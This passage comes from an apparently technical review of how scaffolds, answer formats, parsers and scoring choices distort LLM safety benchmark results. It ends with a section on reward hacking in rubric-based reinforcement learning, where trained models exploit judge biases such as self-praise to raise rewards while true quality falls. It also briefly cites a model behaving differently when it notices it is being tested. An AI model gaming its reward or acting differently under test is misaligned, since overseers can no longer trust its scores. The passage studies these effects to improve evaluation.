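With the multi-agent scaffold, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose passage gives the answer. On ambiguous questions, where "unknown" is correct, it rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. The critic was instructed to look for bias, which probably pushed the model towards "unknown" even when the passage named the right person.

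A further test supports this explanation. Gringras kept the number of model calls fixed and changed only how strongly the instructions warned about bias or misconceptions. The strongest warning about bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points. On questions whose passage gives the answer, "unknown" responses rose from 9.4% with direct prompting to 31.6%. The strongest warning about misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six models, by 0.4 to 18.7 points. Gringras concludes that the wording matters rather than the number of steps, because the mildest wording changed BBQ scores by less than 4 points. That conclusion is less secure for TruthfulQA, where Llama 4 gained 10.3 of its 18.7 points with the mildest wording.

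Map-reduce's gain on the refusal test is weaker evidence of improved safety than it seems. Of the 500 requests, 375 are harmless, so a model that never refused anything would score 75%, slightly above the 74.5% the models averaged with direct prompting. Map-reduce reduced GPT-5.2's refusals of harmless requests from 57.1% to 37.1%, but it also reduced Llama 4's refusals of harmful ones from 94.4% to 83.2%.

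### How map-reduce lost the answer options

In an invented BBQ-style question, a passage mentions two tenants, aged 24 and 71, and the model must choose which of them forgot to pay the rent. The options are the younger tenant, the older tenant and "can't be determined".

The map-reduce scaffold first shows the model the whole question and asks it to write sub-questions, such as "What does the passage say about each tenant?" and "Which tenant is more likely to forget the rent?" Separate calls to the same model, known as workers, each answer one sub-question without seeing the original question. The worker asked which tenant is more likely to forget may have neither the passage nor the option "can't be determined", so it could easily choose the older tenant. The model then receives the workers' answers with the original question and all its options. It can still choose "can't be determined",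 but it may now have a worker's confident answer that the older tenant is more likely to forget.

Gringras recorded the text passed between steps in 150 map-reduce runs, half of which began with answer options that the software could detect. Answer options reached the first worker in none of the 150 runs, the second in 3 of 148, and the third in 5 of 125. On ambiguous BBQ questions, DeepSeek chose biased answers 2.7% of the time with direct prompting and 28.9% of the time with map-reduce.

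Neither longer reasoning nor extra calls explains the loss from map-reduce. On a set of 200 questions, asking five models to reason first changed their accuracy by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered it by 5.5 to 30.0 points. In another experiment, three workers each received the full question and a fourth call combined their answers. The models gave 772 correct or safe multiple-choice answers out of 1,100, the same number as with direct prompting.

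Gringras tested whether the missing options mattered by adding them to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them. Five models answered 100 TruthfulQA and 100 BBQ questions with these revised prompts. The table gives the number of safe answers out of 200.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
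| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers, or about 60%. The estimates for individual models are much less certain. For example, the estimate for GPT-5.2 is 40%, with a confidence interval from 4% to 67%.

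The February draft of *Safety Under Scaffolding* attributed the recovered share of the safety loss (40–89%) to format and the rest (11–60%) to "genuine alignment effects". The October version withdraws this division because the new prompt added an instruction as well as the options, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of format.

Adding the options restores the format, but it could also improve a worker's reasoning, because "Can't be determined" indicates that the passage may not settle the question. The unrecovered share is equally hard to interpret. A worker that sees the options but not the passage may answer wrongly because it lacks information, and such an error is weak evidence about the model's values. The experiment also covered only two of the four benchmarks, so its results can't be used to split the overall 7.3 points between format and other causes.

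Whatever its cause, the 7.3-point loss matters to anyone who runs multiple-choice questions through this kind of scaffold. But it may be a poor guide to what a company's customers would experience if they ask open questions, because those questions have no answer options that could be lost.

### The same questions with and without options

Gringras then compared the formats directly by having five models answer 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The questions came from three of the safety tests and two comparison tests, MMLU and a set of factual questions about AI. Each gap in the table is the open-ended score minus the multiple-choice score, calculated before rounding.

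| Test | Questions | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share not sycophantic) | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The scoring changed along with the format. A program checked the multiple-choice answers against a key, while a model judge scored the open-ended ones with a different rubric for each test. A gap between the formats can therefore come from the model's answers, from a lenient or strict judge, or from both. The lower open-ended score on MMLU doesn't rule out a lenient judge on the safety tests, because those tests used other rubrics. The questions about AI don't rule it out either, because there are only ten of them and the confidence interval for the gap runs from −16 to +15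 points.

Gringras had Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, check only 30 of the open-ended BBQ verdicts, and it found none that were too lenient. GPT-5.2 agreed with 90% of 198 scores from the main experiment, but those scores weren't from the open-ended comparison. Human raters could settle the matter by scoring the open-ended replies without knowing the judge's verdicts. Researchers could also write out each multiple-choice answer as a sentence and give it to the same judge.

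Converting a question to an open-ended format can also damage it. Three converted MMLU questions referred to answer options that were no longer there. Excluding them reduced the gap with direct prompting from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

The BBQ gap was larger, at 8.2 points, on questions whose passage gives the answer, and these accounted for about 79% of the total. The gap therefore seems unlikely to arise mainly because open-ended replies can express uncertainty without needing the right option. A vague reply to a question whose passage gives the answer may fail to match the answer key without seeming biased to a judge.

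The February draft reported a BBQ gap of 16.2 points. The gap later shrank because the multiple-choice score was corrected from 83.0% to 94.3%, while the open-ended score stayed at 99.2%. A change in how the program reads answers could explain the correction. Taking the last answer in a reply raised Llama 4's accuracy on BBQ from 76.7% to 93.0% in one condition, although Gringras doesn't connect that change with the smaller gap.

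The draft also treated the map-reduce loss and the format gap as the same problem, because removing the answer options turns a multiple-choice question into an open-ended one. The results don't fit that explanation well, since TruthfulQA scores were higher without options in the format comparison, but map-reduce lowered them by 19.3 points. The October version therefore describes a shared mechanism as a hypothesis.

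Format affected some models much more than others. On the sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% with options and 60.0% without, while Opus 4.6 went from 42.1% to 75.0%. Opus replaced GPT-5.2 as the least sycophantic of the five models when the options were removed. Mistral gained 31.4 points and overtook DeepSeek. Listing the agreeable answer may make models less likely to disagree, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation. Sycophantic and non-sycophantic open-ended replies had almost the same average length, so a judge's preference for long replies probably doesn't explain the difference between formats.

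In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the formats are two methods of measuring one trait. Across the five models, the published scores correlate between formats at about 0.71 for sycophancy and 0.31 for BBQ. Five models are far too few for a firm estimate, and their open-ended BBQ scores are all so close to 100% that there is little variation to correlate. Still, an evaluator couldn't safely substitute one format for the other.

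### Counting refusals by keyword

An earlier version of the study detected refusals with a keyword classifier, which searches replies for set patterns of words. The classifier's labels agreed only weakly with the model judge's (kappa 0.35 on 11,622 replies), and four of five exploratory findings would have been different if Gringras had kept the classifier.

Map-reduce reduced refusals of harmless requests by 15.3 points according to the classifier and 13.7 according to the judge. But the classifier found leaked information in 39.3% of 407 intermediate answers, while the judge found it in 4.4%. On borderline requests, DeepSeek "softened" by 14.2 points according to the classifier but moved 3.6 points in the opposite direction according to the judge. A 28.6-point fall in one measure of agreement also disappeared under the judge. The models fell into three distinct types on clear-cut requests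 but not on borderline ones.

The classifier could mistake long reasoning about a harmful request for partial compliance. Scaffolds produce more of this reasoning, so the mistakes don't cancel out in the comparison with the baseline.

The judge's labels are probably better, but imperfect. Opus 4.6's labels matched them in 94.7% of the rows compared. GPT-5.2's labels matched them much less closely (kappa 0.49) on a sample of about 50 replies, skewed toward longer ones. Scaffolds tend to produce long replies, so this smaller check deserves some weight.

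### Small shares and large effects

Gringras also calculated that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in the 60,112 results, while the choice of scaffold explains only 0.5%. The scaffold figure includes the 7.3-point loss from map-reduce, so it doesn't show that scaffolds hardly matter.

Condition explains a small share of the variance because single answers vary much more than the condition averages do. Each answer counts as 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't, so with about 74% of answers safe, the variance of a single answer is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The averages for the four conditions (75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%) have a variance of only about 0.0009. That is a little over 0.4% of the single-answer variance, close to the published share, which comes from a model that also allows for missing data.

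Effects that cancel out across models don't add to the scaffold's share. With map-reduce, the rate of non-sycophantic answers fell 16.8 points for Opus 4.6, from 49.0% to 32.2%, and rose 18.8 points for Llama 4, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average across five models changed by only 0.4 points, so a developer who relied on it would miss both changes. On TruthfulQA, DeepSeek's best and worst scaffolds were 47.5 points apart.

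The benchmark's large share is weaker evidence than it seems for the paper's conclusion that how one measures safety matters more than scaffolding, because the benchmarks test different properties and differ greatly in difficulty. With direct prompting, the models gave the desired answer 33.8% of the time on sycophancy and 90.8% on BBQ. That gap would produce a large benchmark share even if every test were perfectly valid. Comparing formats gives better evidence because the underlying questions stay the same.

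The sub-questions may help explain why Opus and Llama moved in opposite directions. Some repeated the user's politics, values or opinions, which could pass the pressure to agree on to the workers. Opus wrote such sub-questions for 50.4% of items and Llama for 25.8%. When they appeared, Opus gave a non-sycophantic answer 18.7% of the time, compared with 46.0% when they didn't. For Llama, the figures were 12.4% and 35.8%. Gringras found this pattern after the experiment, and the questions in the two groups differ, so repeating the user's views may not be the cause. The final call also saw the user's full message in every case.

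### Can one number summarise safety?

Developers may want to average several benchmarks into one safety score. Gringras estimated how reliable such a composite would be with the generalizability coefficient, G, which in its simplest form is

G = V / (V + error variance)

where V is the variance between models that would remain if the evaluator chose other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind. The error variance comes from models doing unusually well or badly on the particular ones chosen. A G of 1 would mean that the composite ranks models perfectly consistently, and a G of 0 that its ranking is worthless for predicting other tests.

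The estimate of G is 0.251, with V at about 0.00069, which implies an error variance of about 0.0021. Lasting differences between models have a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, compared with about 4.5 for the errors. Most of the error comes from models ranking differently on different benchmarks. Tripling the benchmarks to 12 and doubling the conditions to eight would raise G only to about 0.51.

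The 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.879 with only five models, so the composite could be anywhere from useless to very reliable. The February draft reported a G of exactly zero. The October version also reports zero for the data before exclusions, which removed answers from the wrong Gemini model. The new figure therefore reflects cleaner data, but the interval is too wide to show that the composite is more reliable than the draft suggested.

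If G is low, a developer has little basis for approving a model on the average alone. The four benchmarks may still all be good. Truthfulness, bias, sycophancy and refusal may be different properties, in which case a model's rank should change from one to another.

### Evaluation settings that reorder models

Evaluators who use the same question format still have many other choices to make. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested how often those choices change which of two models looks safer. It compared three small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, on five alignment benchmarks: TruthfulQA, BBQ, XSTest, ToxiGen (implicit hate speech) and CrowS-Pairs (social stereotypes).

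The researchers combined four prompt templates, three levels of randomness in the models' output, three numbers of worked examples (none, three or five) and two scoring methods. In free-text scoring, the model writes an answer and a program looks for the chosen label. In likelihood scoring, the evaluator takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, so the model writes nothing. Some combinations aren't possible, which left 48 settings for most benchmarks and 12 for CrowS-Pairs. The evaluations produced 612 scores in all.

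For each pair of models, they counted the settings in which the first scored higher (N₊) and those in which the second did (N₋):

flip rate = min(N₊, N₋) / total number of settings

A flip rate of 0 means neither model ever overtakes the other, and the maximum is 0.5. Three models can be ranked in six orders. The table gives the highest flip rate for any pair and the number of these orders that occurred.

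| Benchmark | Settings | Highest flip rate | Orders seen, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.479 | 5 |
| BBQ | 48 | 0.438 | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 48 | 0.354 | 5 |
| XSTest | 48 | 0.292 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 12 | 0.250 | 3 |

On TruthfulQA, one model beat another in 23 of the 48 settings and lost in nearly all the rest. On XSTest, an evaluator could have produced any of the six possible rankings of the three models by choosing the right settings, though one ranking appeared only with the most random output.

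The scoring method accounts for part of the instability. On TruthfulQA, all 12 settings with likelihood scoring produced the same ranking, while free-text scoring produced four different rankings, with flip rates as high as 0.361. In one case, changing only the scoring method moved Qwen's TruthfulQA score by 46.8 points. On ToxiGen, though, rankings changed about as often within each scoring method as across both.

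Li and colleagues also ran Qwen through three popular evaluation packages with nominally the same settings. Its scores differed by 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. Each package drew its own sample of 300 questions, and they scored different things under the same benchmark name. For example, one scored the full answers and another only their letters. The comparison therefore can't show which difference mattered most.

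The flip rate counts every difference in score, however small. With about 295 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so some reversals may be between models that are practically tied. The researchers repeated four of the TruthfulQA settings on three random subsets of the questions and found the same rankings except for one tie, which suggests that chance doesn't explain all the reversals. The models are also small and date from 2024, and the researchers compressed them to run on ordinary hardware. Larger current models may be more stable, although the top rank also changed between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6.

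Two of the four templates would also count as scaffolds. One asks the model to think step by step, and the other tells it to be "a careful and honest assistant". A developer could therefore apply the same count to a scaffold by comparing one model's scores with and without it in every setting. If the stakeholder prompt beat the baseline in, say, 26 of 48 settings and lost in the other 22, a large gain in any one setting would be poor evidence that the prompt works.

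## Whether format-compliance scores inflate behavioural scores

Free-text scoring, which made the TruthfulQA rankings less stable, gives no credit for an answer that the parser can't find. Format compliance, meaning whether an output has the required shape (such as a one-line verdict or valid JSON), can therefore affect a score meant to measure something else. The scorer may treat an unreadable output as a failure, or the evaluation may award points for the format itself.

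### Unreadable outputs that count as failures

A strict score gives credit only for a correct answer in the required format. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, write it as a product:

strict score = q × u

where q is the share of outputs that the parser can read and u is the share of those that are correct.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stakeholder prompt's verdict line raises q from 0.80 to 0.98, and that 70% of readable verdicts are sound with or without the prompt. The strict score rises by 12.6 points, from 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 to 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.686, even though readable verdicts are no more likely to be sound.

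Correctness among readable outputs can mislead too, because the readable outputs in the two conditions don't cover the same questions. The 18 extra readable replies in every 100 may be to difficult questions, on which the model rambled without the prompt. If its advice on those questions is sound only 40% of the time, with or without the prompt, the strict score rises to 63.2%, but correctness among readable outputs falls to 64.5%. The prompt then seems to have made the advice worse, although none of the advice has changed. A scaffold that breaks the format on difficult questions raises correctness among readable outputs, because those questions drop out of the average.

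Comparing the two outputs for each question avoids part of this problem. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) does this for self-revision, a scaffold in which a model reviews its answer and corrects it if necessary. Every question falls into one of four groups.

| First answer | Revised answer | Contribution to the change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Readable | Content effect |
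| Unreadable | Readable | Format gain |
| Readable | Unreadable | Format loss |
| Unreadable | Unreadable | None |

The contributions add up exactly to the change in accuracy. Across 29 model-task combinations, mostly with Qwen3.5 models of up to 9 billion parameters, nearly every large gain came from answers becoming readable. The largest gain was 14.5 points, for the 9-billion-parameter model on MMLU, and only 0.8 of those points came from questions where both answers were readable.

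Changing the prompts could reverse the result. The first prompts marked the place for the answer with a bracketed placeholder, which models sometimes copied unchanged, and encouraged long revisions that ran out of space before reaching the answer. Revising lowered the 2-billion-parameter model's MMLU score by 5.3 points with those prompts and raised it by 8.0 points with repaired ones. But even with the repaired prompts, revising lowered the score by 2.3 points on questions where the answers before and after revision were both readable, because the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

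Chen and colleagues point out that the revision helps determine which questions have two readable answers, so the content effect doesn't isolate the effect on reasoning. A model may also change its answer in the same revision that makes the answer readable. To test this, they kept the text the models had written, added a request for the final answer, and let the model produce only an option letter or a number. The 14.5-point gain fell to 5.3. In the six combinations where at least 8% of first answers had been unreadable, forcing a readable answer closed 55% to 85% of the gap between the total effect and the content effect. The remaining 5.3 points may be a real improvement, or the extra request may have helped.

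### Points for the format itself

Format can also raise a score when the parser reads everything. Let F be the average format score, B the average behaviour score and w the weight of format in the total:

total = wF + (1 − w)B

Suppose a rubric gives format a weight of 20%, and the stakeholder prompt raises F from 0.40 to 0.98 while B stays at 0.60 (invented numbers again). The total rises from 0.08 + 0.48 = 0.56 to 0.196 + 0.48 = 0.676, a gain of 11.6 points. B could fall by 14.5 points before the total dropped below the baseline. If a reply in the wrong format also scores zero for behaviour, the rubric penalises the same fault twice.

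Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, scored format and content separately. They gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B the same tasks in test-like and everyday wording. In one task, the model had to repair a short program and return only the corrected code inside a marked block. With reasoning set to high, the test-like wording raised the share of replies with a correct block by 26 points. The share whose code passed a content check didn't change, and the share that passed both checks rose by 5 points. A rubric that averaged the two checks would have shown a gain of 13 points.

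Each condition had only 19 programs, so 26 points is five programs and 5 points is one. The content check searched the code for expected patterns without running it, so it could also have missed a real improvement.

Test-like wording didn't always improve compliance. On calculations with exact answers, the share of replies that contained only the answer fell by about 40 points, as expected, because the test-like prompt asked for steps and the everyday prompt asked for the answer alone. Accuracy rose by 2 points at medium reasoning and 12 at high, with 50 runs per condition, so the wording may sometimes improve content as well. Ahmed and colleagues interpret the changes in style as a sign that the model noticed it was being tested, but the explicit instructions could explain many of them.

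Their citation task shows a weakness of lenient scoring. The test-like prompt required exactly three references, each with a DOI (a publication's permanent identifier), and the model supplied three in 35% of replies at medium reasoning and 25% at high. The everyday prompt allowed the model to say it was unsure, and every reply passed, although about three quarters contained no references. Neither score measures whether the references exist.

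### How much of a training gain is format

The most detailed measurements of the parsing problem come from research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. Unlike a scaffold, RLVR changes the model's weights, but evaluators of either method use a parser to compare outputs from before and after the intervention, so the same error can occur.

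In one experiment by Chang and colleagues, training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's strict score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 64.3 points. The strict parser read only the number after four hash marks. The gain on the same outputs was 4.6 points with a lenient parser, which used the last number in the reply when the marks were missing. Before any training, rewording the request alone raised the strict score from 11.1% to 54.4%.

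Human annotators also read a sample of the replies and decided which answer each one committed to. Their readings give a gain of 2.1 to 4.8 points, depending on how one counts unclear cases, with a 95% interval from −27 to +30. The sample is large enough to show that the strict score exaggerated the gain, but too small to show that there was a real gain.

Developers often cite a model's gains on subjects it wasn't trained on as evidence that it has learned something general. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of such gains comes from answer format. Asked about a runner's speed, a base model ended its reply with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After training, the model gave the letter B in a box, a mathematical notation for a final answer. A parser that reads only boxes marks the first reply wrong and the second right. On 500 science questions, the box-only parser showed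 a gain of 30.6 points from training. Lyu's parser, which accepted an answer in a box or in the text, showed a gain of 9.8 points.

Lyu pooled 46 such comparisons on three multiple-choice tests, using four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. The average reported gain was 22.5 points, but it fell to 4.0 with the more flexible parser, so format accounted for 82% of the gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 87%). The figure was 77% when language models read a sample of the replies instead, without being told which model wrote each one.

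The 82% depends on several choices. Lyu pooled only comparisons with a clear reported gain, and including every comparison with a non-zero gain lowers the share to 75%. Most of the 46 comparisons also used a parser that accepted only boxed answers. On the same 500 science questions, a parser that also accepted letters in the text found a gain of 1.0 point, and one that looked for a line beginning "Answer:" found a loss of 1.8. The share also varied with the prompt. For one pair of models on MMLU, it was 86% and 88% with the study's two main prompts but 31% with a third. Format accounted for only about 2% of the gain in a pair of 32-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained with a different method. The base model in that pair already boxed nearly every answer when asked.

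### Rewarding format alone

Researchers can also estimate the role of format by rewarding a model only for format during training. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, rewarded models for presenting a valid mathematical answer in the standard way, whether or not it was right. For about the first 15 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved as fast with this reward as with a reward for correct answers. About 85% of the total improvement came in those steps, and accuracy then levelled off.

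The final results varied widely by model. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests, and the last column is the gain from the format reward divided by the gain from the correctness reward.

| Starting model | Before training | Format reward | Correctness reward | Format gain as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 41.0% | 43.1% | 87% |
| Qwen-Math-7B | 36.6% | 51.6% | 53.0% | 91% |
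| Qwen-Math-72B | 56.2% | 62.6% | 64.5% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.2% | 13.1% | 101% |
| OctoThinker-8B (based on Llama) | 18.7% | 30.4% | 38.7% | 59% |
| Mathstral-7B (based on Mistral) | 23.6% | 27.7% | 32.9% | 44% |

One of the three tests has only 30 problems, so a single answer on it moves the three-test average by 1.1 points. The shares may also overstate the artifact, because a format reward can produce real gains as well as easier parsing. The models' solutions became much less repetitive early in training, and a model that finishes its solution before it runs out of space may give more correct answers under any scoring method.

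Models that already follow instructions gain much less from a format reward. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a format reward as a control for a reward based on a model's confidence in its own output. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the format reward raised an instruction-trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 76.2% to 77.4%, while the confidence reward raised it to 82.3%. Xin and colleagues' format reward had raised Qwen-Math-7B, which was not instruction-trained, from 50.8% to 72.6% on the same test. The confidence reward beat the format reward in 25 of 30 combinations of model and test and lost by less than a point in the other five, so its benefit probably didn't come from format alone.

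In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) gave the model the same help with format before and after training. In one control, they started the answer box for the model and allowed it 32 tokens (short pieces of text) to answer. Training still raised accuracy from about 8% to 14%, a gain of 5.5 to 5.8 points. In another control, a larger model's reply began with the required marker and could contain only a number. Training raised its accuracy by 9.7 points, from 17.7% to 27.4%.

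The training template suppressed the model's thinking, which lowered the baseline, so a third control used the normal template. The trained model still scored 6.0 points higher than the original. Two of the three controls rest on a single training run. Each control also removes a different shortcut, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain would remain if all of them were removed at once.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Lyu's 82% is a share of a reported gain, while the 5.5 to 9.7 points are the gains that remained after a control. Lyu's comparisons also leave an average gain of 4.0 points. Whether format accounts for most of a gain depends mainly on how often the starting model already puts its answer where the parser can extract it, which varies with the model, the prompt and the parser.

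The answer also depends on what counts as format. With the template that suppressed thinking, Lin and colleagues' small model gained 26.4 points on new problems, and much of this gain came from the model working at length again. The model was giving more correct answers, so the gain isn't a parsing artifact, even if one calls it an effect of the template. By the same reasoning, a scaffold that gets a model to use an ability it already has produces a real gain.

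### When format hides ability

A poorly matched format can make a model look less able than it is. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, took arguments from three encyclopedia articles on ethical theories. They gave models the premises and asked for the conclusion, or gave them the conclusion and asked for the premises. A model judge then matched the answers with a reference list. The score combined precision (the share of the model's claims that matched) with recall (the share of the reference claims that the model found):

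F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51. The scores were low partly because the prompt required models to list every conclusion the premises supported, while the reference contained only one. A model that gives only the right conclusion has an F1 of 1. If it adds three others, its recall is still 1, but its precision falls to 0.25 and its F1 to 0.4. Models also lost credit when they split a reference conclusion, such as the claim that deception and promise-breaking are both wrong, into two correct halves that the judge didn't match to it.

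Kierans and colleagues then varied the prompt on a new set of five models. Telling the models how many premises to supply raised F1 from 0.510 to 0.662 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.488 to 0.665 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A short explanation of what counts as an argument raised F1 for most models, by up to 0.11 when the prompt also named the ethical theory. Removing the source passage rarely lowered scores and often raised them, perhaps because the passage had supplied extra claims to list. A stricter format didn't always help. When the prompt asked for exactly one conclusion, GPT-5.1's F1 rose to 0.667 but Gemini's fell to 0.200.

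Each of the five models scored between 0.65 and 0.68 under the conditions that suited it best. Kierans and colleagues call this a ceiling because they chose the conditions after seeing the results. Giving every model the same improved instructions is a fairer comparison, and it raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.58. GPT-5.1 still led by about 0.09, so format doesn't explain all the differences between models.

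Even the fairer comparison may exaggerate the role of format. The improved instructions included the number of premises, which came from the reference answer and so gave the model some information about the content. The scores are also rough, since the judge agreed only moderately with a human rater (kappa 0.52) and a single model generated all the reference arguments.

In a scaffold evaluation, underestimating a model's baseline ability can produce a false gain. Models would score much higher with a scaffold that told them how many claims to give than with the original prompt. The scaffold's developer might conclude that it improved moral reasoning, when it had mostly corrected a mismatch between the prompt and the scoring.

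### Two ways to count a failed run

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, a software fault in Anthropic's service ended many runs before they produced an answer, mostly in the two scaffolds that plan before they act. The main analysis counted the failed runs as wrong, and a second analysis excluded the runs with this fault. The table shows the difference between the best and worst of three scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7.

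| Level of difficulty | Failed runs count as wrong | Affected runs left out |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easier) | 13 points | 3 points |
| Level 2 (harder) | 14 points | 28 points |

On the harder tasks, the planning scaffolds gave better answers but lost more runs to the fault, which hid half of the difference between scaffolds. On the easier tasks, most of the simplest scaffold's lead came from the others crashing more often. The 28-point spread mentioned earlier therefore depends on leaving out the affected runs.

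Leaving out the runs affected by the fault assumes that they would have succeeded about as often as the rest. This is doubtful if the fault occurred mainly during long web searches, since those tasks may also be the hardest. Counting the runs as wrong gives a better estimate of what a customer would have experienced that week, but a worse estimate of how the scaffolds would compare without the fault.

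### Compliance as a skill, and three separate scores

For a company whose software reads the verdict line, the strict score comes closest to what its customers would get.

A model can also lose its ability to comply with a requested format. Chang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to put its answers in a box, then asked it to put them after four hash marks instead. Before training, the model used the marks in 95% of replies when asked. In four of five training runs, this share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points, and nearly all the replies without the marks had a box instead. In the fifth run, it rose by 2.5 points. Scores from a parser that accepted either format showed almost no effect from the mismatch between the trained and requested formats, so an evaluator using only that parser would have missed the problem.

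A reply can follow the required format and still report the wrong answer. On a harder set of problems, a model trained to use the hash marks gave the correct answer in a box and a wrong one after the marks in 67 of 500 replies. In one of them, it worked out −50 and then reported 50. Strict and lenient scores can also move in opposite directions. When Lin and colleagues kept only the part of the training that mainly lengthened the model's replies, its lenient score on GSM8K rose, but its strict score fell by nearly half.

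Evaluators should report three scores separately, each covering every item in the test. The strict score counts a reply only if it is correct and in the requested format. The lenient score accepts an answer wherever it appears in the reply, using the same rules with and without the scaffold. For the content-only score, a reader who doesn't know which condition produced a reply judges the answer or behaviour itself, even if no parser could read the reply. Any points a rubric awards for format should stay out of the behaviour total.

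Rescoring stored outputs with a second parser costs little because nobody has to run the model again. Lyu also recommends naming the parser and reporting how many of the baseline's outputs it could read. For the stakeholder prompt, a report might contain these invented results:

| Measure | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts the strict parser can read | 80% | 98% |
| Strict score | 56.0% | 68.6% |
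| Lenient score | 64% | 69% |
| Content-only score | 70% | 70% |

Here the prompt makes sound verdicts easier for software to find, but not more common. A company that needs the verdict line has a good reason to use the prompt, but these results don't show that it reduces flattery.

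## What models learn when the rubric is the training target

Training rewards can reinforce more than format. Developers also use whole rubrics as the reward, mainly for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. The model learns to repeat whatever scored well in training. If that behavior satisfies the rubric better than it serves the user, later evaluations with similar rubrics will overstate how good the model is.

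### From criteria to a reward

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, each training question has its own list of weighted criteria. The model writes several replies, and a judge decides which criteria each reply meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward as

R = (weight of desired features present + weight of undesired features absent) / total weight

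The usual training method, group relative policy optimization, compares each reply with the others to the same question:

advantage = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and repeats this on new questions for hundreds of steps.

Suppose the model writes four replies to the restaurant question, and they score 3, 2, 2 and 1 out of 3 on the simple rubric for stakeholders, uncertainty and flattery. Their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the top reply is the tidy one that tells the user to go ahead, training makes that reply more likely. If the reply with the sound advice scores 2, training doesn't encourage it.

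Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as

J = r + B + ε

where r is true quality, B the judge's bias and ε noise. This is the earlier sum of construct, method and error, except that training now pushes the model towards replies with a large B. They define reward hacking as a rise in the average B while the average r stays level or falls. The definition is strict. A model whose quality rose by 1 point while B rose by 20 wouldn't meet it, although nearly all of its gain would be an artifact.

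Nobody can observe r directly, so the researchers added a bias of their own. An ordinary judge scored each reply, and a detector added 0.5 to the score whenever the reply contained a chosen feature. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with four such features on two sets of tasks. The table shows the training step at which the model began to exploit the bonus.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction-following tasks | Medical questions |
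|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Never | 68 |
| A fixed format | 301 | Never |
| Praise of its own answer | 478 | 460 |

In the six runs with exploitation, the total reward kept climbing while the ordinary judge's score levelled off or fell. The model began exploiting a feature sooner if that feature already tended to occur in successful replies. Early in training, the odds of self-praise were only about half as high in successful replies as in the rest, which may be why the model took so long to exploit it, though six runs are too few to establish this. Self-praise also did the most damage. On a medical test, the untrained model scored 42.8, the model trained without an added bias scored 47.4, and the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1.

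### Exploiting the judge's errors

Ordinary judges have biases that nobody has labelled, so researchers look for them using a stronger judge that plays no part in training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's replies to a separate medical test. Both scores rose at first, but around step 240 the score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score from Sonnet fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

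A constant bias in either judge couldn't make the two scores move in opposite directions, so the divergence is better evidence of exploitation than the size of the gap. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out Sonnet becoming less accurate as the replies grew stranger.

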